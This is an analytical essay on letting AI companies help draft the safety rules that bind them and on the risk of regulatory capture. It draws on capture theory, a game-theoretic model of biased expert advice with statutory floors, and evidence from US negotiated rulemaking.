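# Industry co-design of AI safety rules and the risk of capture

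## What is co-design of safety rules, and what counts as capture?

In December 2026, six technology companies and a White House task force agreed on dates for the companies' safety measures, including hiring an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

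This is a loose case of co-design, which means letting regulated companies help draft, test or revise the rules that will bind them, beyond commenting on a finished proposal. Governments have a practical motive for co-design, because companies that train AI models know things about those models that officials do not. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, partly for that reason. The motive can also be political. When the administration announced the accord behind the December dates, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The risk is capture, in which companies steer a rule away from the public interest and towards their own.

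### The forms of co-design

Co-design covers very different amounts of power. The table runs from the least drafting power for companies to the most.

| Form | What the companies do | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Respond to a text that officials have already drafted | The draft and the final decision |
| Expert workshop | Advise officials while they draft | The pen, and the freedom to ignore the advice |
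| Negotiated committee | Bargain over a draft with officials and other affected parties until they reach consensus | A seat at the table, and the formal proposal that follows |
| Code of practice | Help write a document on how to meet a binding legal duty, then choose whether to sign it | The legal duty itself |
| Technical standards committee | Supply engineers who write test methods and specifications | The choice whether the law refers to the standard |
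| Pilot or sandbox | Try out a draft rule, or run a product under relaxed rules, and report the results | Supervision, and the decision to revise |
| Company-written safety plan | Choose and write down their own safety measures | The duty to have a plan and follow it |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Run or fund a body that sets and enforces rules for its members | Oversight by an agency, in some cases |

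Written comment is not co-design by this definition, and the table includes it as the zero point. The table's order is rough. For example, a company in a pilot may write very little text, but it produces the evidence officials will use to revise the rule, and that can matter more than the wording. Much also depends on whether there is a statutory floor, a minimum requirement that no committee or company can lower. The December pledges resemble company-written safety plans, except that the accord puts no legal duty behind them.

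### Notice and comment as the baseline

*A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Burrows and Garvey, 2011) reports that US agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names its legal authority for the rule. Anyone interested may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the text. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the comments, and the rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can vacate it if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority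 or skipped a required step. Agencies may skip the notice-and-comment procedure for guidance documents, contracts and military or foreign affairs, or where it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A voluntary accord is not a rule, so the officials who negotiate one don't have to publish a draft, take comments or answer them in writing.

Industry also influences rules made through notice and comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on public comments. Early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence, but later work with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do have an outsized effect on final rules. But a researcher named Love analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments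 came with no change to the binding text. Love concluded that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Any comparison of co-design with notice and comment is therefore between different degrees of industry influence.

### Workability

Supporters of co-design mostly promise more workable rules. A workable rule is clear and technically feasible, officials finish it on time, and companies follow it in practice. A rule can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An order to do "adequate" safety testing is quick to write and feasible to obey, but developers couldn't tell from it when to stop testing. A ban on any model ever producing a false statement is clear, but no developer could comply with it.

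AI rules are hard to time well. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that regulators of fast-moving technology have to write rules before the questions are settled, and that cumbersome procedure then stops them from updating those rules. He therefore favors relying on general law, such as negligence and fraud law, and adding little new regulation. Someone who accepts his diagnosis could just as well conclude that officials should involve companies in writing the rules, because companies see the changes first.

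A rule can be workable without protecting anyone. Compliance rates are especially misleading, because companies will readily follow a rule that requires only what they already do. We would expect nearly 100 percent compliance with a very good rule, but also with an empty one.

### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The modern theory of capture starts with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but later writers have associated the article with the idea.

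Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because established companies would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. He used this reasoning to explain US quotas on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year.

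His statistical evidence came from the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways specialised in long hauls and so faced less competition from them, and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks across 48 states. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly, allowing a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

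The Texas and Louisiana weight limits are hard to explain as road protection. The general pattern is weaker evidence of capture, because road quality, a public-spirited reason for a weight limit, had an effect in the same equation as the railways' private interest. Stigler nonetheless held that one should deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online publication from the University of Chicago, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

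Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out to replace that inference with a stricter one. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could refute.
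2. Show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Suppose a draft AI rule requires outside experts to test a model before release, but the final rule lets the developer do its own testing. To show capture, a critic would first have to explain why the public needed outside testing, then compare the two texts to show that the change left people less safe. Finally, the critic would have to show that developers pressed for the change and that officials agreed because of that pressure, rather than for another reason such as a shortage of qualified testers.

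The first step is contentious. Carpenter and Moss mention two candidate measures of the public interest, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. In a later essay in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for AI where a legislature has passed a relevant law. A voluntary accord has no statute to measure it against, so its critics have to argue for a standard themselves. The words "consistently or repeatedly" are also hard to apply, because a pattern needs several cases and governments have written few rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

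Intent is the hardest part to prove because the evidence is usually inside the company. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error. Wei and colleagues, who adapted the concept to AI, define capture as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest. This simpler definition is better for judging procedures. A weakened safety rule does the same damage whether the companies meant to weaken it or sincerely believed their own advice, and a good procedure should guard against both. Dropping intent makes loose accusations easier, so it requires better evidence that industry influence caused the outcome.

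### Why agreement with industry proves nothing alone

People often allege capture because a rule matches what a company asked for. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argues that several generations of research have found such matches, but few of the studies ruled out other explanations. The public and the industry may want the same thing. Officials may have weighed a company's circumstances for sound reasons. The benefit to industry may be a by-product, a coincidence or a mistake. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners is practically certain to find some.

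Even a frank private letter may not prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first US railway regulator, in place because it would come to share the railways' views and shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is one interested man's prediction, not evidence of what the commission did. They say the US case that comes closest to meeting all three parts of their test is airline regulation under the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count had allowed no new trunk airline since 1938. Even there, they find proof of industry action elusive.

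The same caution applies in reverse. A company that loudly opposes a final rule may already have got the worst of it removed.

The right response to capture depends on how strong it is. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new regime, and weak when industry influence has reduced the rule's net benefit without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. It makes sense to repair a weakly captured rule rather than abolish it, because abolishing it would lose the benefit that remains.

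### Dilution and entrenchment

Capture can do two kinds of damage. The first is dilution, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, where a rule ends up weaker than the public interest requires. The cause may be weak text, lax enforcement or a change in who has authority. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, which freed those banks from the laws without anyone amending them. Most of the 17 AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared dilution, in the form of weak, lopsided or missing rules.

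A rule causes entrenchment when it burdens new or smaller competitors more than established companies. Entrenchment counts as capture only when the established companies brought it about. Stigler's theory is mainly about this kind of capture, and Dickinson expects it from laws written specially for AI, because large technology companies have the most to gain from shaping them.

A strict and useful rule can still entrench large companies. Suppose that proper safety testing costs $10 million per model. That is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $20 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two real cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of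 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither case shows that the rule was a bad idea or that big companies wrote it.

Established companies may also come to favor a rule they never sought. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he presumed that they valued the cost as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss respond that inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support for the rule would explain the firms' behavior equally well.

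The main reason to distinguish the two kinds of damage is that they call for opposite remedies. Tightening a diluted rule can raise the fixed costs that entrench incumbents, and exempting small developers to help competition can leave a dangerous model outside the rule.

### The channels of influence

Lobbying is the most visible channel of industry influence. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry organisations hired 85 percent of them. Staff also move between regulators and industry. In 2011, a US telecommunications commissioner who had cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions left for a senior post at the cable company Comcast. Carpenter and Moss treat cases like this as reason to suspect capture, which still has to be proven.

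A shared outlook is harder to see. Officials who deal constantly with an industry may come to think as its managers do, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, call this cultural capture. They expect it to produce dilution more often than entrenchment, because companies can easily unite in arguing for lighter regulation, whereas a barrier to entry divides them.

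Control of information matters most for co-design because officials invite companies in to provide information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this control works in notice-and-comment rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives and puts almost no limit on what people may send. Well-funded parties send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions throughout the life of a rule. Public interest groups run out of time, money or expertise and drop out, leaving the agency with one side's account. Wagner calls the result information capture. It can happen to honest officials and, unlike capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, even when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

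The evidence from AI only partly fits her account. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, but their data cover only public comments. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 15 of the 17 experts described companies setting the agenda by steering which problems officials discuss and which measurements they treat as standard, and nine described companies choosing what information to release or withhold. These are the impressions of people in universities, government and civil society, and do not measure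 any effect on a rule. But a developer that alone can test its unreleased model does not need to overwhelm officials with documents, and dockets will not record what it leaves out of a drafting meeting.

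## When is a biased expert's help worth having?

Officials need developers' knowledge, but developers gain from lenient rules, so their help can make a rule both better informed and more lenient. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard economic model of this trade-off. Later economists have used it to work out when a decision-maker should ignore a biased expert, ask for advice, or hand over the decision.

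### The model

Suppose a regulator has to decide how much a developer may change an AI model before repeating its safety tests. The rule's leniency is y, where 0 means the developer must retest after every change and 1 means the rule is as loose as the public interest could ever justify. The right leniency is t, which the developer knows because it has seen how its models behave after changes. The regulator knows only that t lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

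The regulator's loss is (y − t)², so a large error is much worse than a small one. The developer pays for the tests, so it wants a leniency of t + b, where b is a bias that both sides know. With a bias of 0.2, the developer always wants a rule that is too loose by a fifth of the scale.

The regulator can choose among four arrangements:

- **Write the rule alone.** The best guess is y = 1/2, and the expected loss is 1/12.
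- **Ask for advice, then decide.** The expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of different messages the developer can credibly send. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.
- **Let the developer write the rule.** The developer sets y = t + b, and the loss is always b².
- **Let the developer write the rule above a statutory floor.** A minimum level of safety is a maximum level of leniency, which the law here sets at 1 − b. The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2.

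The table gives the regulator's expected loss for a small, a medium and a large bias. Lower is better.

| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Advice | 0.016 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full drafting by the developer | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Drafting above a floor | 0.0023 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

The first row is constant because the developer's bias can't affect a regulator who doesn't listen. A loss of 0.083 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.29, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1.

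### Why advice is vague

If the regulator believed any number the developer reported, the developer would report t + b, the true value plus its bias. The regulator would then learn to subtract b, the developer would exaggerate further, and precise numbers would soon be uninformative. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the true value.

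With a bias of 0.05, the developer can credibly say whether t is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The regulator then picks the middle of that range. The ranges get wider towards the lenient end because the developer is always tempted to claim that a lenient rule is safe. The developer is more believable when it asks for a strict rule, since that goes against its interest.

With a bias of 0.2, the developer can only say whether t is below or above 0.1. The regulator picks 0.05 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so advice helps mainly in the rare cases where the rule should be very strict. The regulator still does better with advice than without it, but its loss is almost four times as large as with a bias of 0.05.

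When b is 0.3, even that distinction is lost. Suppose a developer's model needs the strictest rule, so t is 0. The developer would like a leniency of 0.3. If it admits the truth, it gets about 0, and if it keeps quiet, it gets about 0.5, which is closer to what it wants. So it keeps quiet, and the regulator is back to guessing. This happens whenever b is at least 1/4.

A more elaborate conversation can do somewhat better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, studied a neutral go-between who hears the developer's report and passes on a recommendation that the regulator may ignore. The best go-between adds some randomness, which weakens the link between what the developer says and what it gets, so the developer loses less by being honest. Even then, the loss can't fall below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.07 at a bias of 0.3. That is better than guessing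 but worse than drafting above a floor.

### Why handing over the pen can be better

A developer that writes the rule has no reason to hide what it knows. The rule is always too lenient by b, but it tracks the truth exactly. When b is 0.05, the loss is about a sixth of the loss under advice. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a decision-maker should prefer delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In this example, letting the developer write the rule is better than relying on the regulator's guess until b reaches about 0.29.

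This result should make us suspicious of a common compromise, in which officials write the rules themselves and consult developers closely. In the model, this is worse than letting developers draft the rules whenever their advice contains any information at all, because the regulator loses more in accuracy than it gains by avoiding a known bias.

When b exceeds 0.29, however, a rule that is certain to be too loose by b is worse than a guess. At 0.3, letting the developer draft the whole rule gives a loss of 0.090, while guessing gives a loss of 0.083. If those were the only choices, the regulator should exclude the developer completely.

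### What a statutory floor adds

When the developer's bias is 0.3, a legal floor that caps leniency at 0.7 makes its help worth having. If t is below 0.4, the developer still writes the rule it wants, which is too loose by 0.3. If t is above 0.4, the developer wants a rule looser than the cap allows, so it settles for 0.7. That is the middle of the range from 0.4 to 1, so it is what the regulator would choose if it knew only that t was above 0.4. The average loss in that range is a third of what it would be under full drafting. The total loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the 0.083 from guessing.

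The floor helps much less when the bias is small. It cuts the loss from full drafting by 7 percent at a bias of 0.05, 27 percent at 0.2 and 40 percent at 0.3. At a bias of 1/2, the best floor leaves the developer no useful choice, so the regulator might as well write the rule alone.

According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1977 that this kind of capped discretion is the best way to delegate in this setting. Ball and Gao also show, in a more general setting, that a more biased expert should get less discretion. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no binding rule, even one that chooses outcomes partly at random, can do better than the cap. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) applied the same reasoning to regulating a monopolist that knows more than its regulator.

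But the regulator has to keep its promise to accept any rule above the floor. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the developer proposes a leniency of 0.5. The regulator can work out that t is 0.2, and would like to tighten the rule to 0.2. If developers expect this, they will stop revealing what they know, and the regulator will get only vague advice again. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off too, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. So officials should focus on setting the floor beforehand, and be reluctant to rewrite a draft that meets it.

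The floor also has to be set by someone other than the developers. A developer that helped to write it would push to lower it until it never binds, and the regulator would then suffer the same loss as if the developer had drafted all the rules.

### Six developers or one opponent

Governments often invite several developers at once, partly hoping that they will check one another. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, tested this idea with a theoretical model in which a decision-maker consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth.

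A developer that wants looser testing rules has no reason to expose another developer's exaggeration, because both benefit from it, but an expert who wants stricter rules does. Six developers who all want looser rules are therefore no substitute for one well-informed expert who wants stricter ones.

The opposing expert in this theory must be well-informed. An advocacy group that has never had access to the model doesn't qualify, because it doesn't know t. Giving the group a committee seat without the test results may achieve little, though whether opposing representatives help on real committees is an empirical question.

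Some later work weakens the result. Lu (2017) required the conclusions to hold even if the experts observe the truth slightly imperfectly. Full revelation is then impossible, although experts with small and opposite biases are still the best ones to consult. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* found that when a decision-maker delegates instead of asking for advice, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and the decision-maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. Krishna and Morgan also assume that every expert knows everything, whereas six developers might each know something different about their own models. The case for an opponent is thus strongest where officials are taking advice on a question that all the developers can answer.

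### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the regulator knows the developer's bias, b, but officials can't look it up, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. A floor can still help without being exactly right. Suppose the bias is 0.3, so that the best cap on leniency is 0.7. A cap of 1, which rules out only what could never be justified, still reduces the loss to 0.072. A cap of 0.5, which is much too strict, reduces it to 0.069. Both are better than guessing. A cap of 0.4 would be worse than guessing, so a strict enough floor cancels the benefit of the developer's knowledge.

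Officials may not know which way an expert is biased. Laussel and Long (2019) analyzed voters who don't know what policy a future politician will prefer, and found that the constitution should set both a lower and an upper limit. The AI equivalent would be limits on both how strict and how lenient a co-designed rule can be. The limit on strictness would be useful if a large developer wanted a costly requirement because smaller rivals couldn't afford it.

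The basic model has no rival developers, so it leaves out entrenchment. A statutory floor prevents dilution, but an established developer can still choose whichever rule above the floor hurts its competitors most. The loss function also treats a rule that is too loose as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which seems wrong if the looser rule could allow a catastrophe. Someone worried about catastrophe should want a stricter floor than the formula gives.

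A regulator that can test models itself has less need of developers' help. Suppose its tests show which half of the scale t lies in. Its expected loss from writing the rule alone then drops from 0.083 to 0.021. With a bias of 0.2, full drafting by the developer still gives an expected loss of 0.040, so it goes from being much the better choice to being the worse one. Drafting above a floor still has the lowest expected loss, at 0.019, if the regulator can set a separate floor for each half, but the advantage is small. A regulator with good enough tests could therefore reasonably decide that co-design isn't worth the trouble.

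Regulators and developers also deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that misleads officials this year may not be believed next year, which should make its advice more honest. The regulator may benefit too, because it can build a reputation for leaving acceptable drafts alone. *Relational Delegation*, by Alonso and Matouschek, models a long-lived decision-maker that deals with a series of experts, and finds that when the experts' bias is small, giving them discretion up to a threshold is best in almost all cases. That result lends some support to the floor, but a frontier AI regulator has had few chances to earn a reputation.

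Finally, real people may be more honest than the experts in the model. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, they wanted opposite ones, and the remaining project was a compromise. The manager could either ask the worker for a message or let the worker choose, with the option of barring some projects.

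Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched their managers', and their messages carried more information than the simplest theoretical predictions allowed. Managers who delegated set tighter limits when a conflict was more likely, as the theory recommends. However, managers often kept the decision for themselves, and the likelihood of a conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated.

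The experiment is some evidence in favor of asking for advice, but it is less reassuring about safety rules, because the workers distorted their messages mainly when interests actually conflicted. A developer may be candid about which file format to use for a safety report but much less candid about whether its model needs another month of testing.

### Do companies supply the information?

All these calculations assume that the developer already knows t. In practice it may have to find out, for example by running months of tests. Ball and Gao study an expert who starts out ignorant and decides how hard to look. Discretion now has another benefit, because an expert with no say over the decision has little reason to learn anything. If the bias is small, the best arrangement caps the expert's choices and also removes the middle option that it would pick if it knew nothing. In the retesting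 example, the law might let the developer justify a light schedule or a heavy one but forbid the default in between, so that a developer who stays ignorant can't choose the schedule it would prefer. Under some assumptions about the effort learning takes, Ball and Gao find that a slightly biased expert is even better than an unbiased one, because the regulator loses less by making ignorance unpleasant for the expert.

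The value of an expert's help also depends on whether officials can check it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the unverifiable talk in Crawford and Sobel's model with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A developer's forecast that a rule will delay its next model by six months is mostly talk, but a test that officials can rerun is evidence. If officials know that the developer ran the test, they can also learn from its silence about the result, because it would have had reason to share a good one.

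The best data on what AI companies share publicly come from Tran and colleagues' study of federal comments. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. They then dropped about four-fifths of the 13,698 comments on these dockets, mostly because they were shorter than two pages. Others were near-identical letters from mass campaigns or files without usable text.

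The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to extract the sources cited in each comment's links, footnotes and reference lists. To check the model, they marked up 101 comments by hand. About 80 percent of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of what they had marked. Errors of that size would distort the comparison only if the model made more of them on some groups' comments than on others'.

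A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but the rate of self-citation was not reliably different in other groups.

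Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length. They cited more than three times as many legal sources, but no more research articles. Tran and colleagues suggest this reflects a division of labor, in which companies write informally and their associations make the documented legal case. Counting only the companies' own comments would therefore understate what industry as a whole submits.

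The study is good evidence that companies' written comments are not an especially rich source of published research on AI. An agency that wants a survey of the literature should ask a university. But citations are a poor measure of the knowledge that makes developers worth consulting, such as unpublished test results that officials can't find on their own. A company that described such a result in its comment without citing a document would score zero for it. These results are also more likely to come up in meetings than in written comments. The study doesn't show whether any citation changed an official's mind.

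## Did negotiated rulemaking make US rules faster, better or less contested?

Since 1983, US agencies have occasionally asked companies and their opponents to negotiate a draft rule before the agency formally proposes it. The evidence does not show that this procedure, called negotiated rulemaking, produces quicker rules or fewer lawsuits, as its supporters promised. Participants rated the process and the resulting rules more highly than participants in ordinary rulemakings did, but the researchers who collected these ratings did not measure whether negotiated rules protected the public better.

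### The procedure

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 allows agencies to negotiate but does not generally require it. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, and Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, describe the steps:

1. The head of the agency decides whether negotiating would serve the public interest. The rule should affect a limited number of identifiable interests, whose representatives are likely to bargain in good faith and agree within a fixed time. An outside convener can help the agency judge this and find the right parties.
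2. The agency publishes a notice that lists the affected interests and the proposed members of the committee. Anyone who feels left out has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat.
3. The committee, which normally has at most 25 members, meets in public. At least one member represents the agency and has the same rights as the others. A neutral facilitator may run the meetings if the committee approves.
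4. The members look for a consensus, which means unanimity unless they unanimously agree to accept less. If they fail, they can still report the points on which they agree.
5. The agency publishes a proposed rule, usually the committee's draft if there is one, and ordinary notice and comment follows. Courts give the final rule no extra deference.

The agency should use the committee's draft as far as its legal duties allow, but nobody can force it to. In a 1996 case, student-loan companies tried to hold the Department of Education to an official's promise to follow the committee's consensus. A federal appeals court ruled that the promise was unenforceable, because public comments would be pointless if the agency had already bound itself.

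In the previous section's terms, this is advice rather than delegation, so companies have a reason to hold back some of what they know.

### The promise

Many agencies reported as early as the 1960s that notice and comment had become more adversarial and formal, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement* (2017), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). ACUS is a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. Philip Harter, a regulatory reformer, submitted a report to ACUS in 1982 that became the standard case for negotiation.

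Harter thought ordinary rulemaking took too long, cost too much and produced rules that people did not see as legitimate. He argued that if the affected parties met face to face, they could concentrate on what mattered most to them and trade the rest. A factory owner might accept a stricter pollution limit in return for two more years to comply. The agency would get better information, and a rule that the parties supported would have a political legitimacy that other rules arguably lacked. Harter also suggested there might be fewer lawsuits, though he expected some.

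When Congress adopted negotiated rulemaking, it especially wanted to reduce lawsuits, but these were much less common than it thought. Representative Don Pease, a leading sponsor of the legislation, said that roughly 80 percent of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations ended up in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former EPA head, and found no analysis behind it. When he checked the court dockets for 1987 to 1991, he found challenges to only 26 percent of the agency's rules.

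### Speed

Coglianese searched the Federal Register for every negotiated rulemaking from 1983, when the Federal Aviation Administration held the first one, to the end of 1996. Seventeen agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They had abandoned 13 and were still working on 19. The other 35 had produced final rules, including 12 from the EPA, seven from the Department of Transportation and six from the Department of Education. Agencies issued about 47,600 final rules over the same period, so fewer than one in a thousand came from a negotiation.

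He counted the days from when an agency announced that it intended to form a committee to when it published the final rule. The average was 835 days. The Coast Guard took 179 days for a rule on Chicago's drawbridges and 1,516 days for one on how ships should plan for oil spills. The slowest rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took the EPA 2,528 days, or nearly seven years.

Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong found that the more substantial EPA rules from the late 1980s took 1,108 days on average, while the four negotiated rules in their study took 778. Vice President Al Gore's review of the federal government relied on this 11-month difference when it recommended more negotiated rulemaking.

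Coglianese looked at all 12 of the EPA's completed negotiations instead of four. The average rose to 1,013 days, and the saving shrank to about three months. Even that saving may not be real, because he started counting later than Kerwin and Furlong did. They counted from the date when a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, so their count included the preparations for a negotiation. For the four rules in both studies, his method gave an average more than four months shorter than theirs. When he added three unfinished EPA negotiations and assumed they would end in December 1996, the average rose to 1,129 days.

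With only 12 negotiated rules, one slow rule can shift the average a lot, and the farmworker rule alone adds more than four months. The median, which is less sensitive to outliers, was 777 days for the negotiated rules and 872 for the comparison group. The gap is again about three months, which the late start of the clock could explain.

Negotiation also takes more work per month. In a second study, Kerwin and Laura Langbein found that participants in EPA negotiations spent about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemakings. An agency that wants to regulate AI quickly should therefore not expect negotiation to help. Even the average of 835 days is long enough for developers to replace the models the committee was discussing, probably more than once.

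### Lawsuits

Coglianese found that companies or other groups had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court. The table compares this with his figures for EPA rules in general. "Significant" rules are those important enough to appear in the agency's published agenda, and "major" rules are mostly those that cost the economy more than $100 million a year.

| EPA rules | Share challenged in court |
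|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules under two large statutes, 1980–1991 | 35% |
| Major rules under the same two statutes, 1983–1991 | 57% |
| Negotiated rules completed by the end of 1996 | 50% |

The 35 percent rate is the fairest comparison, because the EPA did not negotiate its routine rules and only four of the 12 negotiated rules were major. But the figures don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits, because 12 is a small sample. If each rule had a 35 percent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five.

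These figures count against the claim that negotiated rulemaking prevents most challenges. Gore's review reported that only 20 percent of the EPA's negotiated rules were challenged. If that were the true rate, six or more of 12 rules would be challenged only about one time in 50.

The EPA's choice of rules should also have made negotiation look good. The agency followed Harter's advice to pick rules that affected few parties, and it kept its broadest and most contentious programs out of negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar report that some commentators instead think several of the negotiated rules were unusually likely to be slow or contested. Nobody assigned rules to the two procedures at random, so the dispute can't be settled completely.

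Coglianese argues that people sue over rules they or their representatives agreed to because negotiation gives them new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat, what the agreement meant and whether the agency kept to it. Public comments, the White House or Congress can also lead the agency to change the agreed text.

In 1991, oil companies, carmakers, environmental groups, states and the EPA agreed on principles for the agency's rules on cleaner gasoline, and the press treated the deal as a model. Siegler, who was a lawyer at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, describes what followed from the institute's point of view in *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes*. In 1993, the EPA proposed cuts in nitrogen oxides that the negotiators had never discussed. It later argued that it was free to do so because the agreement didn't mention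 them. In 1994, under pressure from ethanol producers, the agency also required 30 percent of the oxygen in the new gasoline to come from renewable sources, which in practice meant ethanol. The institute sued over the ethanol requirement and won. Tank-truck companies, which were not on the committee, sued because the main rule made them liable for the fuel they carried.

Siegler concluded that the costs of negotiating can far outweigh the benefits and that the government can too easily abandon a deal. She was speaking for an aggrieved party, and the EPA may have had good reasons to want less nitrogen oxide in the air. But an AI developer could have a similar experience if it revealed a weakness in its safety tests during a negotiation and officials then used that weakness to justify a rule nobody had discussed.

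### Harter's reply

Harter attacked these findings in 1997 and again in 2000. He argued that Coglianese had measured time badly, misunderstood the lawsuits and overlooked the main benefit of negotiation, which was better rules. Coglianese rejected all three criticisms in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

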